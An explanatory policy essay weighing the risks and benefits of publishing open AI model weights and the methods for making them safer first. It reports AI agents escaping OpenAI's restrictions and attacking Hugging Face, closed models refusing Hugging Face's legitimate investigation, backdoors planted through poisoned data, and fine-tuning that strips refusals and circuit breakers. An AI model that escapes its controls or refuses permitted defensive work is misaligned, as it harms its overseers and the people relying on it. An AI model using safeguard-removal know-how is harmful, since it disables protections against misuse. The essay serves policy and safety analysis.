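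Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, applied this method in December 2026 to open-weight models published since May 2024. He used one fixed version of Artificial Analysis's index because popular indexes of AI ability often change their tests. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work, gives a lag at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on 3 December, was 64 days behind when its weights came out.

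A model's lag is smallest at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score stayed the same afterwards, so its lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) instead averages the lag of the best open-weight models since the start of the year. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compared the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need.

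| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability, averaged since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
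| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability on the day of release | About 2 to 6 months |

The estimated lag depends as much on the choice of test as on the method. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a model look better than it is. Estimates based on public tests may therefore understate the lag.

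The trend is also unclear. The British institute had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap there seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. A lag in months also doesn't measure how much closed models improve during that time. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* puts the model about six months behind but points out that each month now brings more progress than it used to.

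### What defenders can do with the time

The lag gives defenders some warning. When a closed model shows a new ability to find flaws, its developer can give software makers access first, and they have a few months to make repairs before criminals can download something similar. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. In July, the British institute cautioned that its results couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's leap. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August, about four months after Mythos Preview, nearly matched it on one test, the Chrome flaws.

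The low rating for hacking in 2024 also depended on the assumption that defenders would keep having better tools than attackers. The lag roughly measures how far ahead defenders can be, but they benefit only if they have access to the closed models and act in time.

Even security fixes can help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before users receive the update, and anyone who reads it can work out what was wrong. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the user. Software makers would have to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, because more months of warning wouldn't solve this problem.

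A four-month lag would help less against a biological threat than against a software flaw, because a company can repair a browser in days, while it takes much longer to develop a vaccine, produce it and get it to people. The lag could be tolerable for software flaws but far too short for biological threats.

### Closed weights can leak

Keeping weights closed reduces these dangers only until someone leaks or steals them. In early 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and people were soon sharing the weights online without permission. A spy agency that stole a frontier model would be more likely to keep it to itself. The agency could remove the safeguards and use the model without the developer's knowledge, while outside researchers still couldn't examine it.

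Any estimate of the added danger should account for theft, which can happen even if the weights are never published. If a hostile government already has a copy, publishing the weights gives that government nothing new, though it still makes them available to criminal gangs. Rivals can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without theft, by training their own model on its answers.

Criminals misuse closed models too. A developer can watch for this, but a request to find the flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from an attacker. If the developer allows such requests, it will help some attackers, but blocking them all would also block defenders.

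Closed models can cause harm even without a malicious user. The agents that escaped OpenAI's restrictions in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. OpenAI controlled the computers they ran on, so it could shut them down. If someone had run the same agents on a private copy of the model, only that person could have shut them down.

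## What is gained by publishing weights?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with closed models, which refused to help, so they used an open-weight model instead. Supporters of publication often cite this case. They also say that published weights help researchers, lower prices, protect privacy, and free users from dependence on one company or government. Some of these benefits require publication, but developers could provide others while keeping control of their models.

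### Research that needs the weights

Publishing weights lets outside researchers study how a model works internally. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found the circuit that the smallest version of GPT-2 uses to complete a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". OpenAI had published that model's weights in 2019. The researchers recorded the numbers inside the network as it read one sentence, inserted some of them while it read another, and checked how the answer changed. They couldn't have done this through an ordinary API, which shows users only the model's outputs. Even OpenAI (2024), which by then kept its flagship models closed, told the US government that published weights had helped academics study the inside of models.

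Published weights also let testers separate a model from the service around it. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The slant remained when the testers ran the downloaded weights themselves. With access only to DeepSeek's own app, they couldn't have ruled out that the slant came from the company filtering the answers.

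In a third case, Anthropic's researchers retrained GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals. Its developer could have prevented this if the model had been available only on the developer's own servers. The benefit to research is partly circular, because publishing the weights created the danger that the researchers were measuring.

Outsiders need access to a model for such research, but the developer doesn't have to publish it. In its exercise with a planted fault, Anthropic gave three teams the weights and training data without publishing the model. But the developer then chooses who gets access. If the model is published, critics can study it without permission, and others can repeat an experiment years later on the same weights.

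Supporters also compare weights with open-source software, in which many people read the code and report flaws, but the comparison is weak because people can't read weights in the same way. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have shown that 250 poisoned training documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. The Manhattan Institute says that checking a published model for backdoors is difficult and may be impossible. It also says there is no public evidence that a state has planted a backdoor in any Chinese model.

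### Prices and competition

A closed model's developer decides who may sell access to it. But any company with enough servers can offer an open-weight model if its copyright licence allows this, so hosts compete until the price is close to the cost of computing.

The price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 has fallen from $20 three years ago to $0.40 in 2026, Carey writes in *Mozilla Report*. Mozilla attributes the drop largely to open-weight releases, but better chips and more efficient software must have contributed too, so the figures don't show how much of the saving came from publishing weights. Comparing rival products gives more direct evidence. GLM-5.2 performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*.

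Customers have adopted Chinese open-weight models quickly. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, these models handled 1.2% of tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese labs had more than 45% of the weekly total by April 2026. OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, so the share among ordinary users is probably lower. Chinese models also made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

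Closed models still have advantages. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test of AI agents, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model scored 67.9%. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that businesses also find open models harder to deploy, support and govern.

It is less clear who will keep paying to train models that anyone can sell. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of use but only 4% of revenue. If both figures describe the same market, closed models earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of use. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) responds to worries about investment by arguing that customers who switch have decided the best closed models aren't worth the extra price. That is a good answer to a closed lab that is losing customers, but it doesn't explain how an open-weight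 developer recovers its training costs when other hosts can undercut it. Chinese developers get some state support, and Meta and Nvidia have other businesses to pay for their models, so the low prices may depend partly on sponsors who could withdraw their support.

### Privacy and independence

A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep its patient records in the building and disconnect the computer from the internet. It can also keep the same version for years, which matters if it has tested that version carefully. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* cites this kind of control as a reason companies build on open models. Running a model locally also saves time. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which must respond without waiting even tens of milliseconds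 for a distant server and must keep working when the connection fails.

These benefits are greatest for small models. A hospital that wants to use a model as large as Kimi K3 will probably have to rent servers from a host, so its records will still leave the building. It can at least choose a host it trusts, including one in its own country.

Running a model locally protects the data users give it but doesn't make its answers trustworthy, because any flaws in the weights remain. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws if the request mentioned a topic such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. The consulting firm Booz Allen reported in June 2026 that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government.

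Independence is the benefit of open weights that closed models can least easily match. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and customers worldwide lost access for 19 days. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the withdrawal and cited the order as evidence that people couldn't rely on American models. The Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* makes the same argument for countries such as India, where, without open weights, a foreign government could switch off a national capability overnight.

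No government can switch off a downloaded copy, but the copy gradually falls behind newer models. Its owner still depends on somebody to publish the next model and on a few companies to make the chips. A country that moved all its public services from Claude to GLM would be safe from an American order to cut off access, but it would take on whatever Z.ai had trained into the model. It would be more independent if it could choose among open-weight models from several countries.

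### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders in hours instead of the usual days. The staff had to submit real attack commands, which the closed models' filters mistook for misuse. They ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers instead, so the records, which contained stolen credentials, didn't leave the company. Hugging Face recommends having a model ready to run on one's own servers before an attack, but says that its experience is no argument against safeguards on closed models.

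Developers of closed models can make exceptions for defenders they trust. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber Program, and Anthropic gives vetted organisations early use of its hacking models through Project Glasswing. But vetting takes time, and no developer will vet in advance every small company that might need help at short notice. An open-weight model is available to all of these companies, and equally to their attackers.

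Giving defenders the same model as attackers may not be enough. thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need a better model, and need it first, because attackers can do a lot of damage before everyone has repaired their software. A shortage of talent also used to limit criminals, but it limits them less when AI can do the skilled work.

The head start matters if, for example, a new model can find a serious flaw in widely used software, and the software's makers and users need two months to repair it.

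- If the developer publishes the weights immediately, attackers have up to two months to exploit the flaw.
- If it gives defenders access first and publishes four months later, the repairs are finished before attackers get the model.

Now suppose the model can help someone make a dangerous virus, and a vaccine takes twelve months to develop and distribute. If the weights are published immediately, people are unprotected for up to twelve months. If they are published after four months, people are still unprotected for eight. Defenders also need to know which virus to prepare for, whereas they can look for flaws in software that already exists.

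For software, broad access can help defenders overall, especially if defenders get it first. The benefit depends on whether people install the repairs. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* quotes Dario Marino, one of the institute's fellows, warning that the firms most at risk of attack invest too little in defence. Marino thinks cheap AI tools could help them catch up.

The case for broad access is much weaker in biology. Amodei fears that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while a defence would take years. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* replies that attackers also face practical obstacles, such as suppliers who screen orders for synthetic DNA, and that closed models can provide much of the same text. Those obstacles suggest that attacks will be rare, but they don't show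 that publishing a model would help anyone make a vaccine sooner. A closed model's provider can also refuse suspicious requests or report the people who make them.

### The letter of July 2026

These arguments became a public dispute after the release of Kimi K3, when the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July an association of startups wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 companies that wanted to keep using foreign models, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with much larger backers, followed two days later. Nvidia and Microsoft led the campaign, and Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to promote it.

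The signatories urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give startups and researchers more computing power. They acknowledged that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted targeted measures against unlawful copying.

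The letter initially had 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the following weekend. OpenAI had changed its position quickly, since Axios had published *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) on 22 July. On 27 July Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open models for defence. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

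Most of the companies involved had money at stake:

| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the letter | Sells the chips that open-weight models run on |
| Meta | Signed at launch | Its free models undercut closed rivals, while advertising pays its bills |
| Palantir | Signed at launch | Is building custom open-weight models for US agencies with Nvidia |
| Replit | Signed at launch | Builds its product on other companies' models and wants lower prices |
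| OpenAI | Signed within days | Sells closed models, but may fear officials deciding which models it can offer |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells closed models and accuses Chinese companies of distilling them |

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, concluded that the signatories probably had some genuine concerns, but that all also had a business interest in preventing a ban. Anthropic's refusal probably also reflected both concern and business interest, so motives are little help in deciding the question.

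Amodei explained Anthropic's position in a statement on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition, he argued, but would do nothing about criminals. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and his second was that people would misuse powerful models or that the models themselves would be badly aligned. He proposed three measures:

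1. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling.
2. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to go through safety tests before release.

He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, increase competition. But he doubted that publishing weights necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He thought such questions should be answered by testing each model.

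The first measure would hurt Nvidia directly. The US government already bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to mainland China but allows limited sales of its older H200 chips with a 25% surcharge, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*.

Mike Masnick of Techdirt (2026) accused Amodei of opposing a ban on open-weight models while asking for a ban on everything that makes good ones possible. He argued that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, cracking down on distillation does nothing for safety and only holds back cheaper competitors. He considered distillation a form of learning, not theft, and noted that Anthropic trained its own models on pirated books and paid their authors a large settlement. He also warned that mandatory testing could become paperwork that only the largest companies can afford.

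Masnick's argument about distillation works against Amodei's second fear but not the first. A safety test would do nothing about a model that an army trains in secret, while a crackdown on distillation might slow that army down. But this reason for a crackdown is about competition with China, and it would apply even if every Chinese model were closed. Masnick has a stronger argument about the cost of testing. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, but a small company that came close to the frontier would have to pay for the same tests as Google. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so it would need China's agreement.

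The Next Web found a different inconsistency. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic objected that other models could do the same things. The July signatories similarly argued that restrictions take tools away from people who follow the rules and leave the capability available elsewhere. But as The Next Web acknowledges, a company can withdraw a model it sells access to, but not one it has published. Anthropic can therefore consistently defend selling access while worrying about publication.

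### Antitrust protection in return for open models

In September 2026 Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the labs also wanted legal protection to cooperate against security threats, theft and distillation. In October Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposed making the labs give something in return:

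1. A lab that claims the antitrust protection commits to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule.
2. Independent evaluators assess the risks of each model before release.
3. If the model passes, the lab publishes the weights, and any host can offer it.

American companies already publish the weights of some models, but only when they choose to, so businesses can't plan around the next release. A release schedule would let businesses plan, and would give customers who want an open-weight model more alternatives to Chinese ones.

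The trade works only if the labs need what the government is offering, and antitrust officials doubt that they do. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. In a 2014 statement, the government already reassured companies that share technical information about cyber threats. The statement doesn't clearly cover agreements on how fast to develop models or when to release them, so protecting those agreements would help the labs most, but it would also be most dangerous to competition.

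The models would have to be good enough to win users from Chinese rivals, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the labs' intellectual property. Gupta, Fuller and Speer concede that few models may meet all these conditions. In hacking, at least, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 already comes close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public. An American model clearly better than GLM-5.3 might fail the risk assessment, while a weaker one might attract few users.

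A fixed schedule would also put pressure on the evaluators, because a failed assessment would leave the lab unable to deliver what it had promised. The government could reduce that pressure by scheduling assessments instead of releases. A lab would then keep its antitrust protection as long as it submitted a serious candidate on time, even if the evaluators decided against its release.

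## Can a model be made safer before its weights are published?

Under the Manhattan Institute's plan, a lab could not publish the weights of a model that failed its risk assessment. It could try to remove the dangerous abilities and submit the model again. The change would have to be in the weights, because the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers don't come with a downloaded model, and it would have to survive fine-tuning by people trying to restore the abilities. The lab could also widen access in stages, so that defenders can prepare before anyone downloads the model.

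### Leaving dangerous facts out of training

A model can't repeat a laboratory procedure that it never learned. To see how far this protects a published model, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from all the text they had collected, and others from text without potentially dangerous biology. The filter worked like this:

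1. An AI model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology.
2. A program searched the training documents for those terms. About 92% of the documents passed.
3. In the strict version, the researchers removed all the others, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.
4. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and kept the harmless ones. This cut the share removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%.

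The classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers then tested the models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Some questions were easy to guess, and always picking the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time. In a harder version that didn't let the models compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated subjects, common sense and reading.

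Next, the researchers simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. That is more than ten times as many steps as the best safeguards added after training can withstand.

The attack is still small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think finding good training material may be the bigger obstacle. The dataset they used for the attack, along with its test questions, cost its makers over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. This difficulty might stop a lone criminal, but probably not a government. As a precaution, the researchers published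 their models but not the documents they had removed.

Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing facts. In another test, the filtered models did well when each question came with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The researchers note that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model. That is less reassuring if the model can not only look up the answer but also explain the paper and correct the reader's mistakes in the laboratory.

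The method also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from the training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns precise scientific facts from a few documents but needs no special knowledge to be abusive.

The models tested were small and fairly weak, so the results may not hold for the most capable models. Thinking Machines, the AI company run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raises this problem in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A capable enough model might work out the missing knowledge by general reasoning. This should be harder in biology, where much of the knowledge consists of experimental results that nobody could deduce. In software, a model can find a program's flaws by studying its code.

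### Can a developer filter out hacking?

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, safer before publishing it. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company had noticed that the model got steadily better at hacking as its training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

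It then compared the result with a version that had kept the security material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The models received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code they chose. The table also includes scores on a second test, ExploitBench, reported in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

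| Model | Weights | Moonshot's test | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Published | 33.3% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with security material | Not published | 90.5% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | Published | 81.0% | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Published | 85.7% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Published | 57.1% | 54.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | – | 91.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | – | 100 |

Without the filter, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from Kimi K3 to its successor. The filter prevented 9.5 points of that rise, about a sixth.

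How much this hinders an attacker depends on the attack. Suppose that the scores apply to real targets and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If an attacker has three flawed programs to choose from and needs to break only one, the released model succeeds more than 99% of the time, and so would the unfiltered one. If the attacker has to break five programs in a row, the filter matters more:

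- unfiltered: 0.905⁵ ≈ 61%
- released: 0.81⁵ ≈ 35%

One likely reason for the modest effect is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. Suppose a program crashes when someone enters a very long name. A programmer trying to fix it and an attacker trying to exploit it both look for the place where the code fails to check the length. A developer can remove every text about attacks and still teach the model this skill. Colville concludes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it as long as general coding ability keeps improving.

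Moonshot's experiment can't show how much better a thorough filter would work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start, but nobody has published an experiment like theirs on a model the size of K3.1 Pro, and running one would be extremely expensive.

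The small reduction put the released model behind DeepSeek's on Moonshot's test, where the unfiltered version would have been the best open-weight model in the table. But Colville reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave the released model the highest hacking score of any open-weight model on its own tests and found that the model refused no questions on safety grounds.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This comparison understates the added danger, because the providers of those closed models can filter requests and block users. Moonshot also argued that its model would help people check old software that rarely gets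 a security review. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't depend on how the model ranks against closed models.

Other Chinese companies have made similar cuts. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Moonshot's comparison of the two versions is more useful to outsiders than a company's announcement that it has removed something, because the comparison shows how little the removal achieved.

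### Training that resists tampering

A developer can also leave the knowledge in the training data and then train the model not to use it. Refusal training is the simplest way, but it changes very little inside the network. Thinking Machines cites studies showing that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, and that researchers can switch them off by removing a single pattern from the network's internal numbers.

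Circuit breaking tries to go deeper. It trains the model towards two goals:

- On harmless text, the network's internal numbers should stay as they were.
- On dangerous text, they should become unrelated to what they were.

Two patterns of internal numbers are "unrelated" here if multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives zero. Suppose a dangerous question produced the numbers (3, 4) before training and produces (−4, 3) afterward. Then 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0, so the new pattern has no overlap with the old one. Later parts of the network that relied on the old pattern no longer receive the information it carried. Real networks use thousands of numbers instead of two, and developers apply the method at several layers.

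Developers can train a model to resist attacks before releasing it. In latent adversarial training, they disturb the numbers the model computes internally in the way most likely to produce a dangerous answer, and train the model to withhold that answer anyway. In Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), they simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and then adjust the weights so that the same attack would achieve less.

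Özcan and colleagues called TAR promising but early-stage. According to O'Brien and colleagues, two outside groups found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the models' writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues considered it too delicate and resource-intensive to include in their own experiments.

Researchers tested circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training. Both versions quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which didn't teach them any dangerous biology. A hospital that adapted such a model to its own records could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. In earlier studies, attackers could consistently undo this kind of training within several hundred steps.

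This is probably because training a finished model to be safer mostly hides its dangerous abilities, so fine-tuning can restore them much faster than a model could learn them from scratch. If the dangerous material was filtered out of the training data, the model has few such abilities to restore.

Circuit breaking can still make up for one weakness of filtering. Models with this safeguard did worse at using dangerous facts that the researchers supplied in the prompt, and models with both safeguards best resisted several kinds of attack. But every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the facts, as a determined attacker would.

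Another idea is to encrypt the weights. Özcan and colleagues mention Deep-Lock, which might allow only people with a key to modify a model. But a key holder who can unlock the weights might also be able to share the unlocked copy, so the developer would have to trust every key holder.

### Knowledge in removable parts

A filtered model is less useful to people with a good reason to know what the developer removed, such as a vaccine laboratory that needs advanced virology. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer that wants one version with virology and one without has to train two models, which is far too expensive for frontier models.

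Researchers at Anthropic and AE Studio, a software company that also works on AI safety, developed a cheaper method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code.

1. The researchers add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. According to *Anthropic Develops GRAM* (2026), each module consists of extra neurons in every layer.
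2. They sort the training text by subject.
3. When the network learns from ordinary text, the general weights change as usual. When it learns from a virology text, the training directs the changes into the virology module, so the knowledge collects there.
4. After training, they can delete any module and keep the others.

If a model has four modules that can each be included or left out, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of it. A developer could keep the complete version on its own servers for approved laboratories and publish the version with no sensitive modules.

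Deleting a module removed the targeted ability and left the others intact, much as if the model had never trained on that subject. The ability was also harder to restore by fine-tuning than it was after "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, said that nobody can jailbreak a model into revealing knowledge that its weights don't contain. That is true of the model's own knowledge, but *Deep Ignorance* suggests that people could still give it the missing facts.

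AE Studio calls the research on GRAM preliminary and reports tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 560 times the size of the largest of these. The cybersecurity results are the least likely to carry over to strong models, since a model that programs as well as Kimi might rebuild much of its cybersecurity skill without the module.

An older way to get a similar result is to train one filtered model and then teach the sensitive subjects to a small add-on for approved users. The forum post *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes this as a competitive alternative. Both approaches are safe for publication only if the developer leaves the sensitive part out of the files, because anyone can switch on a module that is included but switched off. The developer would also have to protect its complete version from theft.

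In his July statement on open weights, Amodei called modular training a promising way to make them safer. If it works on large models, Anthropic would have less reason to keep all its weights closed, at least on grounds of biological risk.

### Opening a model in stages

If a developer can't remove an ability, it can delay publication while defenders prepare. Thinking Machines proposes widening access step by step and gives each step a purpose:

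| Access | Who gets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Early use through an API | Trusted defenders | Find and repair flaws before attackers can use the model |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Vetted defenders | Build tools that detect attacks or repair software |
| Access to the network's internals | Vetted safety researchers | Study how safeguards fail and what the model can do without them |
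| Monitored use | The public | See how people misuse the model |
| Download | Anyone | Run and adapt private copies |

The company says that a model doesn't have to reach the last step, and that one it holds back today might become safe to publish once defences have improved. But it hasn't decided what evidence each step should require, how to measure whether defenders are ready, or what should halt a release. It promises a more detailed framework.

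A usable rule would need numbers. For example, if defenders with early access found 400 serious flaws in common software, the developer could promise to publish the weights only after software makers had repaired 95% of them and 90% of users had installed the repairs. Someone would have to justify those percentages, and the rule would not cover flaws that the defenders hadn't found, but outsiders could at least tell whether the developer had kept its promise.

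Without such a rule, the company decides for itself, as it did with its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned a version to comply with harmful requests. This version was no more dangerous than existing open-weight models, so the company judged that publication would add little risk. The test was sensible and similar to OpenAI's for gpt-oss. But Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's full weights were available on launch day, so the launch didn't show how the later steps would work for a model dangerous enough to need them.

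Thinking Machines also gave outsiders little to check. Willison (2026) complained in *Inkling* that the model's documentation was much shorter than usual for an American lab and that the part on training data contained almost nothing of interest. According to Axios, Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data from other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer that relied on filtering would need to check such data too, because another model's answers could reintroduce facts the developer had removed.

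The company also has a commercial interest in the options in the middle of the table, because it sells Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune models on its servers. It argues that this level of access provides most of the benefits of openness. That may be true for a business that wants a customised chatbot, but this access doesn't help a hospital that can't send its records elsewhere or a country that fears being cut off.

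### Who would set the thresholds?

Özcan and colleagues don't want to leave the decision to each developer. They propose that government AI safety institutes set the thresholds together with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. Intelligence agencies could contribute classified information about threats. The most dangerous models would get the least access:

- Anyone could download a model below the risk thresholds, which would probably include most models.
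- If a model was above a threshold but clearly useful to science, only verified researchers could download it. Others might work with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they never receive the weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for either kind of access.

The developer would support its position with a safety case, a structured argument that links a precise claim to evidence. It might claim, for example, that a novice with the model could not make a certain virus any faster than a novice with a search engine. The evidence could be a trial in which novices used a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and the developer would have to argue that the trial resembled a real attack. Özcan and colleagues leave the institutes to decide how much extra help would be too much, but the institutes have different priorities and may not agree.

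Verified downloads are the weakest part of the plan. Özcan and colleagues compare them to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to approved researchers. But Meta shared its first Llama model under a similar arrangement, and it leaked. A sandbox is safer because the weights stay on the host's servers, though researchers then depend on the host.

Howard's objection to licensing applies here too, because the institutes and the companies would decide who may study the most powerful models. Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might never get access to some of these models, and say this could be the safest course. Their answer would be more convincing if rejected researchers could appeal to someone other than the developer.

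A threshold also achieves little if other developers ignore it. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on general tests. Those scores don't show that R1 was equally dangerous, but nobody was applying the same test to both models. Özcan and colleagues therefore want the institutes to coordinate internationally.

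For now, the length of each stage depends on the developer. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. Its two-week delay was long enough to warn a software maker, but is often too short for the maker to write a fix and for most users to install it.

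## Should training data be published?

O'Brien and colleagues published the weights of their filtered models but withheld the biology documents they had removed, since anyone who had them could train the knowledge back in. Most developers, including many that publish weights, withhold all their training data, usually for legal or commercial reasons. Developers can open their data in several ways, and critics of this secrecy don't all want the same one.

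### Describing, inspecting and releasing

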